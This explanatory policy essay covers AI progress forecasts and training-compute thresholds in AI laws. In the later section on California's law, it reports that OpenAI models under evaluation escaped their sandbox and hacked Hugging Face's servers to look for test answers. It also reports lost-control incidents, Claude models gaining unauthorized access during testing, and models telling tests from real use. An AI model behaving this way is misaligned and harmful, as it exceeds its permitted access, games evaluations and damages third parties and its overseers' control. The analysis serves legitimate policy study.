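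Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), of the AI Futures Project, also expected progress to slow as growth in training compute and research staff slowed, before counting any help from AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, they calculated that progress was already behind their scenario, at about 65% of its pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise thought it plausible that progress would slow by 2030, but also plausible that it would accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research.

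### When AI does the research

Economists have a standard way to model that possibility. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how far it multiplies the value of a given amount of compute, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. If it is 1, twice the effort doubles the pace, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, since each doubling of A makes further progress 2^β times slower for the same effort.

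Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if

r = λ/β > 1

because each doubling of A then takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth is steadily exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration fades, though A never reaches a ceiling.

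Naam's original model is close to a special case. When λ is 1, the total work needed to reach quality A grows as A^β, so β corresponds to Naam's exponent. He chose 2, which makes r one half. His series levels off because each AI must design its successor from scratch in a fixed time. If each AI can build on the work already done, the ceiling disappears, but there is still no explosion, as Naam concluded. His AIs then reach intelligences of 2, 3.5, 5.1 and 6.8 instead of 2, 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and every later generation adds almost 2 more.

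Past research gives rough estimates of r. If quality and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times quality doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled. Thorstad's figures show that sustaining Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. That is 4.2 doublings of effort, while capacity, doubling every two years, doubled 21.5 times. This puts r at about 5, far above the threshold. Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with acceleration, provided the improved product can do the research. Thorstad's other objection still applies, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't make it twice as good at research.

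For AI software, estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. If research effort has grown fivefold a year, in line with training compute, then algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year implies an r of 0.7, and 10-fold implies 1.4. Staff numbers have surely grown more slowly than compute, which would raise both figures. Crediting research with gains that came from larger scale makes both too high. The data are not enough to tell whether r is above 1, and r could also change as the easier ideas run out.

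### Is compute for experiments the bottleneck?

Even a high r may not help if AI researchers have to queue for chips. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of how well research labour can replace compute, 2.58 and about zero, imply opposite answers. An elasticity between them shows how a bottleneck would work. Suppose it is 0.5 and labour and compute carry equal weight. Total effort, relative to its starting level, is then

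R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

where L is labour and K is compute. If K stays at 1, raising L tenfold brings R to 1.8, and no amount of labour can bring it above 2.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on the actual speed-up. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights METR's finding of no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI's index of the best models' scores had risen in a straight line since 2024, which shows no such doubling across the field.

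METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct measurement, a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the pilot measured labour on a single task, and a company whose staff work 1.8 times as fast does not necessarily progress that much faster.

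Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI research, discusses the Anthropic assessment in Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*. He argues that a speed-up of about two, achieved mainly through labour, rules out the strongest bottleneck views but not a bottleneck somewhat further on, which he always considered more plausible. The formula above supports this caution. It allows a 1.7-fold speed-up if labour has risen about sixfold, but progress would stall soon afterwards. To refute the later bottleneck, Anthropic would have to go well beyond a twofold speed-up without a matching increase in compute.

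### Two forecasts from 2026

The same assessment greatly changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

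| What they extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

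The agreement is weaker support than it looks because several methods draw on the same company's recent experience. The first row has a further problem because, three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match means relying on a small and unusual part of a model that had just failed a test. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion.

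The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave far later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting contests, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the Anthropic assessment. The difference in milestones does not explain the gap, because the other milestone, outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks, is harder.

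The two forecasts differ most on what happens to returns once AI does much of the research. The AI Futures Project's dates for AI that surpasses experts at everything require r to stay above 1, with little slowdown from scarce compute, long enough for progress to spread from research to all other office work within months. A date around 2050 is consistent with r below 1 or with compute soon limiting research. It also requires the current trend to break or to have little bearing on work outside software. Even at the old doubling time of seven months, the 50% horizon would reach 80,000 hours, a whole career, in 2033. The panel's reasons can't be inferred from medians, so some members may doubt that performance on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

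### What complexity theory can rule out

Complexity theory can rule out some forecasts of guaranteed success. No future AI will have a polynomial-time method for playing perfect chess on boards of any size, or play Go perfectly by searching its whole game tree. If P ≠ NP, no AI will solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Forecasts that depend on guessing a long random encryption key by brute force also fail.

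The theory can also set limits on particular sources of algorithmic progress. Language models spend most of their compute multiplying matrices, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least about n² steps, because any method has to read every entry. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that the number of steps will fall without limit. But researchers can still design models that need fewer multiplications or choose better training data, and both count towards A in the growth model.

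No theorem gives the value of β, the rate at which ideas in AI research get harder to find, because researchers are free to change the problem they are working on. Complexity classes also can't be used to predict how long a model will take to learn a skill, or when it will match a person who faces the same hard problems. A forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027 may well be wrong, but the case against it would have to rest on measurements of research returns, experiment compute and performance on real work.

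## Can a law rely on a training-compute threshold?

Legislators who want special rules for the most powerful AI models have to decide which models those are, preferably before release. Most have chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law applies to a model or its developer. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a threshold is much easier to apply than a forecast of the model's capabilities. But a threshold identifies the right models only if training compute is a good guide to capability, and inferring capability from compute is also the weakest step in the forecasts.

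### The thresholds in current laws and drafts

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model does not pose the risks the act is meant to control. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. Developers of models classified either way must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

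California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the law's definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

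Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but only the large ones must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. Among other changes, they raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million and removed independent audits (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

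New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a critical commentary from August 2026. New York's first version also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, also uses 10²⁶. Anthropic has proposed a lower federal threshold of 10²⁵.

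AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes the three state laws as dealing mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Models that exceed the compute threshold are therefore subject to disclosure and reporting duties rather than banned, so including a harmless model by mistake is less serious than it would be under a law that required a licence.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

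In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute correlates with capability, that developers can calculate it before training and that outsiders can verify it. It also rises with the cost of a training run, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler recommend using the threshold as a first filter, then studying each model more closely to decide which precautions it needs, since they don't treat compute as a direct measure of risk.

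Training compute is fairly simple to calculate, because training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An auditor with access to a company's records can check such a figure against the chip-hours the company used. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that run costs about $140 million, and a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. Most start-ups and university groups cannot afford either run.

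SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, and the criteria for that review favour a measure like compute. They call for a simple test that lets developers tell early whether the law will apply to them and lets outsiders verify the answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that influenced the law, accepts that thresholds are often imperfect but considers them necessary. It advises lawmakers to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number as the technology changes.

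### Models on either side of the line

If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, a small difference in compute makes almost no difference to capability. In the data that Mertens and colleagues collected, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2. Suppose a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ FLOP scores 80% on a test of some dangerous skill. Other models built with the same methods would then score as follows:

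| Training compute | Score |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 45% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 65% |
| 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 79.4% |
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 80.5% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 90% |

The two models closest to the threshold are practically identical, but only one of them counts as a frontier model. Any numerical threshold has this problem, which is tolerable if the threshold also separates models that differ greatly. The model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP makes more than five times as many mistakes as the one trained with 10²⁷, so a threshold between them gives a regulator some information about how models perform.

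Diminishing returns also make a threshold easy to avoid. A developer who had planned to use 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stop just below 10²⁶, and the model's score would fall only from 81% to 80%. If the developer had planned to use 10²⁷, stopping at the same point would double the number of mistakes.

The table assumes that all developers use the same methods. Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, disputed that assumption in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that did worse than Llama 3 8B, which came out the following year with less than a twentieth as many parameters. The example is somewhat weaker evidence against a compute threshold than it looks, because the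 smaller model trained on more than four times as much text and so used about a fifth as much compute. Even so, a fivefold reduction within a year is enough to move many models from one side of a threshold to the other.

Distillation can save far more. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁷ FLOP training a model with a trillion parameters, then has it write a trillion tokens of training text for a smaller model with 100 billion parameters. Writing the text takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the smaller model takes 6 × 10²³. Under the EU act's recitals, the compute used to generate training data counts, which brings the smaller model's total to 2.6 × 10²⁴. California's definition mentions only training and later modifications. The smaller model is well below the threshold in both places, because neither total includes the 10²⁷ FLOP spent training the larger one.

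Users can also make up for some of the missing training with inference compute, which none of these thresholds counts. This has worked for small models in Hex and competition mathematics. The Center for Data Innovation concludes that equally capable models may face different rules. That is clearly possible, and how much it matters in practice depends on how quickly the gap closes.

### What happens to a fixed number over time

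The US government first used the 10²⁶ line in an executive order of October 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. If the compute required for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

A capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP then takes 10²⁵. The table applies the same calculation to other estimates of algorithmic progress. The last column gives the compute needed in December 2026 to match what 10²⁶ FLOP could have achieved in October 2023.

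| Yearly fall in required compute | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 5.1 years | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 8 × 10²² FLOP |

In all three cases, a model as capable as those the executive order targeted could now stay below the 10²⁶ threshold. At the two faster rates, it could also stay below the EU's threshold.

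The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center objects that a definition intended for a handful of systems will soon include a couple of hundred.

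These two trends require opposite corrections. Assuming the threefold rate, lawmakers would now have to lower the threshold about 30-fold, to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for it to mark the same capability as in October 2023. To keep it as far above the largest training runs as it was then, they would have to raise it about 150-fold, to 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The second threshold would be more than 4,000 times the first.

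How the threshold should change depends on the danger. If a model is skilled enough to help someone make a biological weapon, it stays dangerous after better models appear, so the threshold should fall as that skill takes less compute to reach. If defenders can use the best models to find and fix software flaws, an older model may threaten computer networks less, and a threshold that moves with the leading models makes more sense. The EU act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so a developer can more easily argue for an exemption as its model falls behind. That could free a model from the rules while it can still do harm.

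### The 10²⁶ line in 2026

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic and worked on the 2020 scaling laws, said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic is one of the three leading developers, so this is strong evidence that the threshold no longer identifies the most capable models. Grok 3 counts as a frontier model under the state definitions, while most Claude models released more than a year later do not.

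The statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have crossed the line. If any did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53, and it has to publish a framework because its revenue is well above $500 million. But SB 53 requires public transparency reports only for new frontier models, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for models below the line. Anthropic has long published similar reports voluntarily, but another developer with equally capable models might not.

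The disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had recently put leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the limit that McCandlish gave for most Claude models. Both statements can be true, since Sacks was referring to leading models in general. Still, people outside the companies evidently did not know whether some of the best-known models were above or below a legal threshold. An auditor can check a company's chip records, but the public has to rely on estimates or on what the company chooses to disclose.

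California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a related objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. He argued that regulating only the most expensive, large-scale models could give people "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a 10²⁶ threshold. The Claude figures support his original objection.

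### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a legislative hearing briefing from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the models escaped their isolated test environment by finding and using a previously unknown flaw in the software between it and the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to look for them. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

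SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The 10²⁶ line might seem to be the reason, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident is enough to explain it. The statute lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
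- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). There were no reported injuries or damage close to $1 billion, so the hack did not meet the first three definitions. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the state found the hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

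KQED gives a second reason, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion appears only in the fourth definition and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. Whether the fourth definition applied would therefore have depended on whether the models deceived OpenAI or only broke through its controls, and on how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe.

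OpenAI would still have had no clear duty to report the hack if the same definitions had applied to every model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or even to every model regardless of training compute. To close this gap, legislators would have to change the definition of a reportable incident.

OpenAI asked for such a change in August. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover what happened at Hugging Face without requiring a death.

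In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law and its rules on public nuisance, neither of which has a compute threshold. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. General laws like these can cover a model of any size, but courts usually apply them after the harm, and developers cannot easily tell in advance what precautions will satisfy a court.

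### New proposals from California and Anthropic

Two days after the suit, Newsom released recommendations that an expert panel had helped prepare. Under them, state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also proposes broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and baseline standards for all AI companies.

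These are recommendations for future legislation, so the details could change. If the legislature applied the baseline standards to every AI company, the 10²⁶ threshold would matter less. The legislature would probably still need a way to decide which models require the most expensive testing, because an outside audit that OpenAI can easily afford could cost a small company more than the model itself.

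Anthropic's proposed 10²⁵ line would correct most of the 10²⁶ line's drift since 2023, assuming a threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress. It would presumably also cover many of the Claude models that the current state definitions leave out.

According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that a threshold about 100 times below the training compute of the leading models would impose costs that large laboratories could absorb more easily than smaller companies and independent developers. Compliance does have fixed costs, and Anthropic competes with some of the companies that would have to pay them.

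The objection is strongest against a 10²⁵ threshold with no other conditions. A company that can spend $14 million on one training run is not tiny, but it may still lack a large legal or safety staff. Adding California's $500 million revenue condition would exempt such a company from the most expensive duties. A developer that offers its models in the EU already faces a 10²⁵ threshold, so a similar American rule would add less to its costs than Sacks's argument suggests.

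His comparison with the leading models also matters less if the danger depends on an absolute level of skill. With the same methods, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would score 65% on a test where one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP scores 90%. That gap is large, but the weaker model might still be skilled enough to cause serious harm. Better methods or distillation could also eliminate the gap.

### Testing capability instead

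The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would avoid most of the drift, because a small model that can do what a large one does would fall under the same rules.

The main drawback of a law based on capability tests is that it would apply too late. A regulator cannot test a model until it exists, and a law that applied only after a model had failed a test could not govern how the developer ran that test. Harm can occur during the test, as it did in the Hugging Face hack. After that hack came to light, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

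Test results also depend on how much inference compute the testers allow. A model that succeeds at a harmful task once in a thousand attempts on average will almost always fail a single trial, but will probably succeed at least once in a thousand trials. A legal definition based on capability would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, and a budget that seems generous when the law is written may be ordinary a year later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a good result weaker evidence that a model is safe.

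Heim and Koessler's two-stage approach avoids some of these problems. Developers above a low compute threshold would know before training that they need secure facilities and tests, and the test results would then determine the stricter duties. The EU act comes closest to this approach, because exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption, and the Commission can consider other evidence for including or exempting a model. The two-stage approach still misses a dangerous model below the threshold unless somebody notices it and the regulator has the power to add it.

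### Developer size and adjustable lines

A law can also apply to companies instead of models. A company's total spending on AI research includes experiments, distillation and failed runs, so it doesn't fall just because one model becomes cheaper to train. Accountants already know how to audit it. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several company-level measures alongside an adjustable compute threshold of 10²⁶, including more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than $1 billion raised for AI development and more than 500 employees working on AI.

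Company size is also an imperfect test. A large retailer might spend heavily on AI without building anything dangerous, and a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars before it sells a product. Under SB 53, such a laboratory would avoid the duties of a large developer until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, however capable its models were. Research spending would be a better condition than revenue. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

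A third option is to keep the compute threshold but let someone change it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the threshold by regulation, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust its definitions, but legislators replaced this with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The department must deliver its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can act on them. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, and the EU's act mentions better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so.

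A formula that lowered the threshold automatically would be risky, because nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well enough. Anson Ho's 80% interval for that rate runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. To keep pace over two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might have to fall to anywhere between 4 × 10²² and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Hooker suggested setting the threshold relative to other models, for example at a percentile of the compute used by models released in the same year. That would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But a developer could not be sure whether the law would cover a planned model without knowing what its competitors were about to train. The law would also stop covering older capabilities even if they remained dangerous. Regular review by an agency with the power to act seems better than either formula, provided developers get enough notice to plan their training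 runs.

### Capping compute for self-improvement

California's recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill to do this, which Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker presented in December 2026. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to such work, and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would review both limits every quarter.

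The bill would cap compute itself rather than use it as a proxy for capability, so a regulator would not have to guess what a model can do. But the cap would require a definition of self-improvement. AI systems already write much of the code at leading companies, and the same training run can test a safety method and produce a better model. Companies would have to report each month how much compute goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. A company could still choose the more convenient label for work that does both.

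A cap on the share of compute also does not limit the absolute amount. If a laboratory's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 10% of its compute after two years equals 62.5% of all the compute it had at the start. The percentage could be lowered at the quarterly reviews to correct for this.

A compute cap's effect on progress depends on how easily AI labour can replace experiments. Suppose AI has multiplied research labour tenfold, labour and compute carry equal weight, and a cap then halves the compute available for research. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, research effort falls from 1.8 times its original level to 0.95, which cancels the entire gain. With Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58, it falls only from 4.6 to 4.1. The same cap could stop an acceleration or barely slow it, and nobody yet has the data to determine which. The monthly reports could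 help settle this if they also recorded how quickly each laboratory's models improved.
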